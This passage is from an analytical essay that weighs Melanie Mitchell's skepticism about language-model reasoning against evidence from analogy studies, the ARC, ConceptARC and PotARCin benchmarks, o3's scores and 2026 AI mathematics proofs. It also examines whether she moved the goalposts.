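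Some of Mitchell's evidence is open to this complaint. By the time Lewis and Mitchell published the robustness study in a journal in 2025, companies were already selling "reasoning" models trained to work through a problem before answering. Lewis and Mitchell tested none of these models and left them for future work. They preferred simple prompts without examples, as Webb and colleagues had, because they thought this was the right way to test for analogy. That is a defensible choice for a study of GPT-4, but the results don't show what models can do three years later. Lewis and Mitchell suggested that people had done better because they can reflect on their own thinking, which AI systems of the time largely couldn't. Reasoning models were an attempt to add something like this ability.

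Other researchers also still use the old results. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (May 2026) relies on the results for GPT-3 through GPT-4 when it discusses letter strings.

Newer tests exist, but none of them repeats Lewis and Mitchell's comparison with the best current models:

- *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy while GPT-4 and Llama-405B fell short. It warns against concluding much from a single setup.
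- *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solved "next letter" puzzles after seeing two examples. They still had trouble with "previous letter" puzzles. These used the ordinary alphabet, so they don't test what happens when somebody shuffles it.

The kiwi problem in Mitchell's Yale Review essay raises the same difficulty. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis from Oliver's total gets 185 instead of 190. The mistake is revealing because the arithmetic is easy and a child can see that a small kiwi is still a kiwi. A model that makes this mistake seems to have learned that the numbers in school problems are usually needed for the answer.

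But Mitchell uses the example to support her claim that such failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". To show this, she would need to compare older and newer models on new problems of the same kind. The essay gives only the 2025 result and doesn't name the models the Apple researchers tested. Testing a current chatbot on the Oliver problem wouldn't settle the question either, because the problem is now famous and its answer may be in the training data.

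The charge that her evidence is out of date is fair, although it doesn't show that she is wrong. She told Riley in March 2026 that she didn't think LLMs "yet have that kind of capacity", meaning the models of the world that people use to handle new situations. She considers analogy part of that capacity, but her best published experiments on analogy can't establish that LLMs in 2026 lack it.

### Was it really scale?

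Her 2020 prediction was about plain language models, and a bigger network doesn't seem to explain the later improvement. The version of GPT-3 that Webb and colleagues tested in 2022 was a variant of the 2020 model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rated highly. The prompts had changed as well, so the extra training may not explain all of the improvement. Qwen 3-4B, one of the small open models in the 2026 study, can also solve simple letter-string problems, and it has about 4 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

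Since then companies have added training on hard problems with checkable answers, more computation when answering, tools such as code, and large teams of agents. Mitchell writes in her essay that ChatGPT and similar programs "are not simply language models" but "highly complex software systems". She could therefore say she was right, because progress did need more than GPT-3's approach.

That defense is only partly convincing, because the added training and tools still sit on top of a neural network that learned by predicting text, and "something quite different" sounds like more than that. Mitchell also didn't use this defense herself. If anything, she gave scale more credit than the history of GPT-3 supports when she told Quanta Magazine she was surprised by how far sheer quantities of training data had brought AI.

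### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the same interview, the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded Mitchell that about five years earlier she had told him machines didn't seem able to "transfer their brilliance" to anything outside their training. Her example was a program that mastered an Atari game but had to start again if somebody moved the paddle slightly. Strogatz asked whether that was still true. Mitchell answered that LLMs are "trained on everything", so in some sense they don't have to transfer anything, and that she didn't know how to talk about transfer in a field like mathematics.

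She was also unsure what to make of the AI solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, although she called it creative. It reminded her of a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, which combined hundreds of mathematical ideas. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried and how it recognized the right one.

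The interview took place before the largest results. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. Mathematicians then met at MIT to discuss what was left for them to do, as Chu reports in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s and an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. The computer scientist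 Scott Aaronson described the proofs in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

These results are strong evidence, at least for today's best systems, against Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion that LLMs often rely on "narrow, non-transferable procedures" instead of general reasoning. It is hard to see how a narrow procedure for familiar tasks could settle a question that experts had failed to answer for more than forty years.

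The proofs are less clear evidence against her argument about the "first-step" fallacy, the mistake of treating success at a narrow task as progress toward general intelligence. Her comparison with Deep Blue is weaker than it looks, though, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the proofs grew out of a fairly general technology. The companies behind them build language models that also write software and answer questions about almost anything.

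However, a computer can check a mathematical proof, an advantage that most work lacks. Both the Navier–Stokes and the VP ≠ VNP results came with versions that a computer can check. This answers part of Mitchell's question about Lenat's program, since nobody has to sort the valid proofs from the junk by hand. It also means success in mathematics may not spread easily to fields without a checker. Mitchell told Strogatz that even physics has many open-ended questions "that aren't well-formulated" and have nothing like a proof.

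Her main reply to impressive results is that a system's best performance doesn't show that it is reliable, and how much this matters depends partly on whether its answers can be checked. In her essay she writes that AI systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't". If 9,999 agents fail to prove a theorem and one finds a valid proof, the theorem is still proved. But a patient who asks a chatbot one question gets one answer, and may have no way to check it. The number of tries also matters in tests of analogy. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark that compares GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with people, notes that one of its comparisons gives a model credit if any of 12 answers is right, while a person gets a single try.

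Mitchell is right about this, and the autumn proofs don't refute her. But reliability is different from ability, and in 2020 the believers in scaling gave a better forecast than she did of what language models would eventually be able to do.

### Her record on forecasts

Mitchell rarely gives dates, so she seldom risks being clearly wrong. She prefers to explain why other people's forecasts fail. In her essay, she lists Sam Altman's claim that AI will replace 40% of human jobs by 2030 among the predictions she distrusts. She objects that such forecasts rely on benchmarks and treat jobs as bundles of separate tasks. She quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles real professional work.

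The first reason doesn't apply to the autumn proofs, because solving an open problem is real mathematical work rather than a benchmark score, but the second still does. Strogatz thought AI was much better at solving problems than at building theories. Mitchell agreed that jobs like his might change "quite a bit", but added that solving every Erdős problem wouldn't mean that "the average person has to fear for their job".

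Her doubts about AI replacing workers, such as the radiologists in Hinton's forecast, have held up much better than her doubts about what AI can do. Anyone who takes her failed intuition about GPT-3 as a reason to believe Altman's figure is also assuming that employers will soon stop needing people once AI can do their tasks.

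## Does she move the goalposts or make understanding unmeasurable?

Moving the goalposts means accepting a test as sufficient and then rejecting it after a machine passes. To prove that Mitchell did this, a critic has to find an earlier standard that she dropped. A separate charge against AI skeptics is that they define understanding so that no test could show it. Proving this of Mitchell requires showing that she never had a standard a machine could meet.

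People usually make these charges against skeptics in general, not against Mitchell by name. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro argues that some skeptics accept that a machine performs well but dismiss its performance as imitation, whatever it does. One of Gilestro's main targets is the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Gilestro cites a 2023 article by Mitchell and David Krakauer on the debate over understanding in LLMs, but as a description of the moving goalposts, not an example.

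Mitchell has heard similar complaints about her own work, though. In December 2025 she gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and wrote it up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In it, she says people call researchers like her "AI deniers" and tell them their negative results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast.

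### What did she say ARC would prove?

The best test of the goalpost charge is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple example, a row of blue, red and green cells turns into a single red cell, and a row of blue, blue, gray, blue and blue cells turns into a single gray cell. Most people would say that a row of green, blue and red cells should turn into a single blue cell, because the rule seems to be "keep the middle one". Real ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and many of the puzzles are hard.

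In early 2023, Mitchell wrote in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* that a system that could solve ARC's puzzles in general would be "a significant step toward" one with humanlike abstraction. That statement does not commit her to accepting a high score as proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021) reported her stronger-sounding view that AI would never be truly intelligent until it could make analogies. The word "until" makes analogy a requirement for intelligence, but a machine could meet that requirement and still lack others.

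She was also already asking how programs got their answers. The best program at the time solved about 20% of the hidden ARC puzzles by searching through ready-made grid operations, and she objected that it wasn't forming concepts. She first raised this objection against a program that failed most of the puzzles, so she can hardly have invented it to deny LLMs credit.

In the same post, she was skeptical that larger models, or models that also handle images, would ever solve these puzzles, but OpenAI's o3 was solving most of them within two years. That was a bad prediction, which is a different fault from moving the goalposts.

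She came closer to setting a standard in May 2023. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. A trick might solve one puzzle about sameness, but it is unlikely to work on all thirty grids. They wrote that good performance across such a range would be "strong evidence" that the system had understood the concept in a generalizable way. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports overall scores of 91% for people, 52% for the winner of an earlier ARC contest and 25% for GPT-4.

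Strong evidence isn't proof, but readers of the ConceptARC paper in 2023 could reasonably expect that if a model ever matched people on the benchmark, Mitchell would come close to saying that it understood the concepts.

### The o3 result

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on a set of 100 ARC puzzles, or 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this "a genuine breakthrough". Mitchell called it "quite amazing" in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, but had reservations. She had liked ARC because she assumed that solving it would take little training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule and not much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the public puzzles. The version that used more computation made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and gave its most common answer, at an estimated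 cost of over $1 million for the whole test.

Mitchell took the objection about computation from Chollet's original paper, and the official ARC contest already limited programs to 12 hours of running time, though the objection could look like a condition she added afterwards because her 2023 post hadn't mentioned it. The objection about training is weaker. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, someone who was not replying to Mitchell pointed out that people also learn as they go through the puzzles and remember the earlier ones. Mitchell wondered in a footnote whether o3 would have done as well without the extra training.

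She then asked for a larger hidden test set, limits on cost, and checks on whether a system could handle variations on a puzzle, variations on a concept, and the same concepts outside ARC. For variations on a concept, she pointed to ConceptARC. She also wanted to know how well these systems could explain their answers using the abstractions that ARC was meant to test.

### Right answers, wrong rules

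Her group tried this the following year. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 ConceptARC tests to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the models each grid as rows of numbers, with 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and so on, as almost everyone does with ARC. On the first guess o3 got 77% right and people got 73%. (The 91% from 2023 allowed three guesses.)

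A model had now matched people on the test Mitchell had pointed to, but she still didn't accept that the score showed humanlike abstraction. The researchers had also asked each model to state its rule in words. They sorted the answers by hand into rules the puzzle's designers intended, unintended rules that fit the examples, and wrong rules. In the version where models could run code, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

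One of Claude's rules shows the difference. The puzzle was much like the example above, where the answer is the middle color. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. That fits both example rows. But for green, blue, red, which a model would receive as 3, 1, 2, it gives red instead of blue. On the real puzzle, the rule happened to give the right answer.

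This is the best evidence that Mitchell moved the goalposts, and the charge is partly right. She had called good scores on ConceptARC strong evidence, but when a model got them, she gave more weight to how it explained its answers. In her defense, she had said ten months earlier that she wanted to know this, and the 2023 researchers had asked people to describe their solutions and promised to analyze the descriptions later. So she raised the question before she knew how the models would do on it. Still, o3 gave the intended rule for most of the puzzles it got right, so the results support the claim that it understands less often than people do much better than the claim that it doesn't understand at all.

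Beger and colleagues also reported evidence of the models' ability that someone who only wanted to belittle the models would have left out. When the models had to work from pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29% even with code, but it stated the intended rule 40% of the time. The researchers concluded that accuracy underrated the models on these tasks, because the models often saw the rule and then failed at things like working out the size of the grid.

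The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, which is unlikely, the human share of unintended rules would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. In her NeurIPS write-up, Mitchell says people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, which seems to exclude these cases. Including them lowers the figure to about 74%.

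The education blogger Stephen Downes also objected that solvers have to work out what each puzzle's author had in mind. A rule that fits every example isn't wrong just because the author was thinking of a different one. People saw colors while the models were given numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given the same rows of digits would use number patterns too. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning relied on this same number format. That is a fair answer to those who made the claims, but it doesn't show how people would solve the puzzles from digits.

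### ARC after o3

Mitchell may have cooled on at least one test by March 2026. Introducing his interview with her, Riley mentioned "an AI test we both used to like" and said they now had mixed feelings about it. This was his description, and he didn't name the test there. ARC is an obvious guess, since she had called herself "a big fan" of it in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. But she could have lost enthusiasm for a test without breaking any promise about it.

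Two harder versions of ARC have meanwhile come out. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored about 3% in spring 2025, compared with 60% for the average person, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is interactive, so the solver has to explore and work out the goal. The best models scored under 1% at first.

The blog post *Summits and Goalposts* argues that Chollet did not move the goalposts by making new versions of his test, using a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Ptolemy's followers, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to explain what they had already seen. Similarly, a critic of AI can respond to a machine's success with a new test that defines what the next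 success would look like, or can just make another excuse.

Mitchell's group does keep building tests that a model could pass. But its newest one is the hardest to defend. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, went back to the original ARC puzzles in September and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to do five more things with each rule:

- write a program that carries it out
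- say which of five new examples follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but completed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they completed all five at most 8% of the time. The paper concludes that the original ARC should not count as fully "solved".

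Here the goalposts do seem to have moved, although quite openly. Models had passed the original test, and the new one adds five tasks on the same puzzles. Part of the drop comes from requiring success on all five, since a solver with a 90% chance on each of five unrelated tasks would pass them all only 59% of the time. More seriously, nobody gave the five tasks to a group of ordinary people. For the new puzzles, the researchers checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid. They expect that a person who had really grasped a rule could do the rest. That is plausible for repairing a broken example, but much less so for writing a Python program.

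One finding doesn't depend on a comparison with humans. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule but got one of the other tasks wrong. If it had been consistently following its own reading of the puzzle, the wrong answer would have agreed with its program. On the original puzzles, only 21% of such mistakes did. This avoids Downes's point, because a model that contradicts its own correct program is making a mistake whatever the puzzle's author had in mind. However, the models did each task in a fresh conversation, so they couldn't look back at the program they had written, as a person doing all five tasks in one sitting could.

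The PotARCin paper mentions ARC-AGI-3 only in passing, so it sets no standard for that test.

### What would change her mind?

Gilestro rightly challenges skeptics to say what a machine would have to do to change their minds. Their answer has to be a test that somebody could run and that applies equally to people and animals, and they have to choose it before seeing the results.

Mitchell didn't offer a test like that when Quanta Magazine asked her what would count as evidence of understanding. She suggested that deep understanding might just mean understanding something along many dimensions at once. Her more practical answer is the set of six principles from her NeurIPS talk, which she borrowed largely from psychologists who study babies and animals:

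1. Notice your own tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the success is robust and general.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate performance, meaning what it does on a test, from competence, meaning the ability behind it.
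6. Study its failures, and take negative results seriously.

These are rules for running experiments, and most of them can help a model as easily as hurt it. The fifth, for instance, led her group to give o3 credit for rules it couldn't carry out.

Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums, shows how the second principle works. Hans had already passed one control by answering when his trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real. Oskar Pfungst then demanded more tests. This wasn't moving the goalposts, because he had a specific rival explanation, that Hans was reading the questioner's face, and he chose tests on which the two explanations predicted different results. If Hans had kept getting the sums right when the questioner didn't know the answer, that would have been evidence against Pfungst's explanation.

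Mitchell's best experiments test whether a model has a concept by changing something the concept doesn't depend on. A model that has the concept "middle" should still find the middle when different numbers stand for the colors, while a model that relies on the usual numbers should start making mistakes. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models depend too much on the usual numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Gilestro is suspicious of skeptics who dismiss a performance because of the process behind it, but here the process affects which puzzles a model can solve.

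Her experiments therefore imply a fairly definite standard. A model would do well if, about as often as people do, it solved new puzzles, stayed accurate on variations of them, gave the same rules people give, and used those rules consistently in other tasks. Researchers can measure each of these, so the charge that she makes understanding unmeasurable fails. But she hasn't set a pass mark, so she can always say that a model has come closer and still falls short.

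### Would people pass?

The best reply to Mitchell is that people also take shortcuts and fail on variations, as her own studies show. People got more than a quarter of the ConceptARC tests wrong on the first guess, and they sometimes gave the wrong rule for a right answer. They average 64% on the original ARC's public evaluation puzzles. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A test like PotARCin, which has no proper human scores, risks making that mistake.

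Mitchell accepts the principle, and most of her experiments do include people. She also admires psychologists for testing claims about humans just as strictly. In her NeurIPS write-up she describes a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a different puppet push it down. The babies then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they changed where it bounced, the babies' choices changed too. The original study's first author disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Psychologists have questioned and retested this result over 17 years, so it isn't prejudice to ask for a second experiment on a chatbot.

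Changing a test of intelligence can be reasonable, because a machine can pass the test and thereby show that it was a poor measure. Many people once thought that chess required general intelligence, but Deep Blue won without it. Mitchell wrote a column for *Science* in August 2024 called "The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence", and in her post on o3 she cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Chollet, too, has said that ARC is "not an acid test" for general intelligence.

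This defense gets weaker with each use. One test may have been bad, but a critic who rejects every test after a machine passes it learns little from any of them. Mitchell's group could answer most of the complaint by giving PotARCin's five tasks to ordinary people and announcing, before testing the next model, what score would change their minds.
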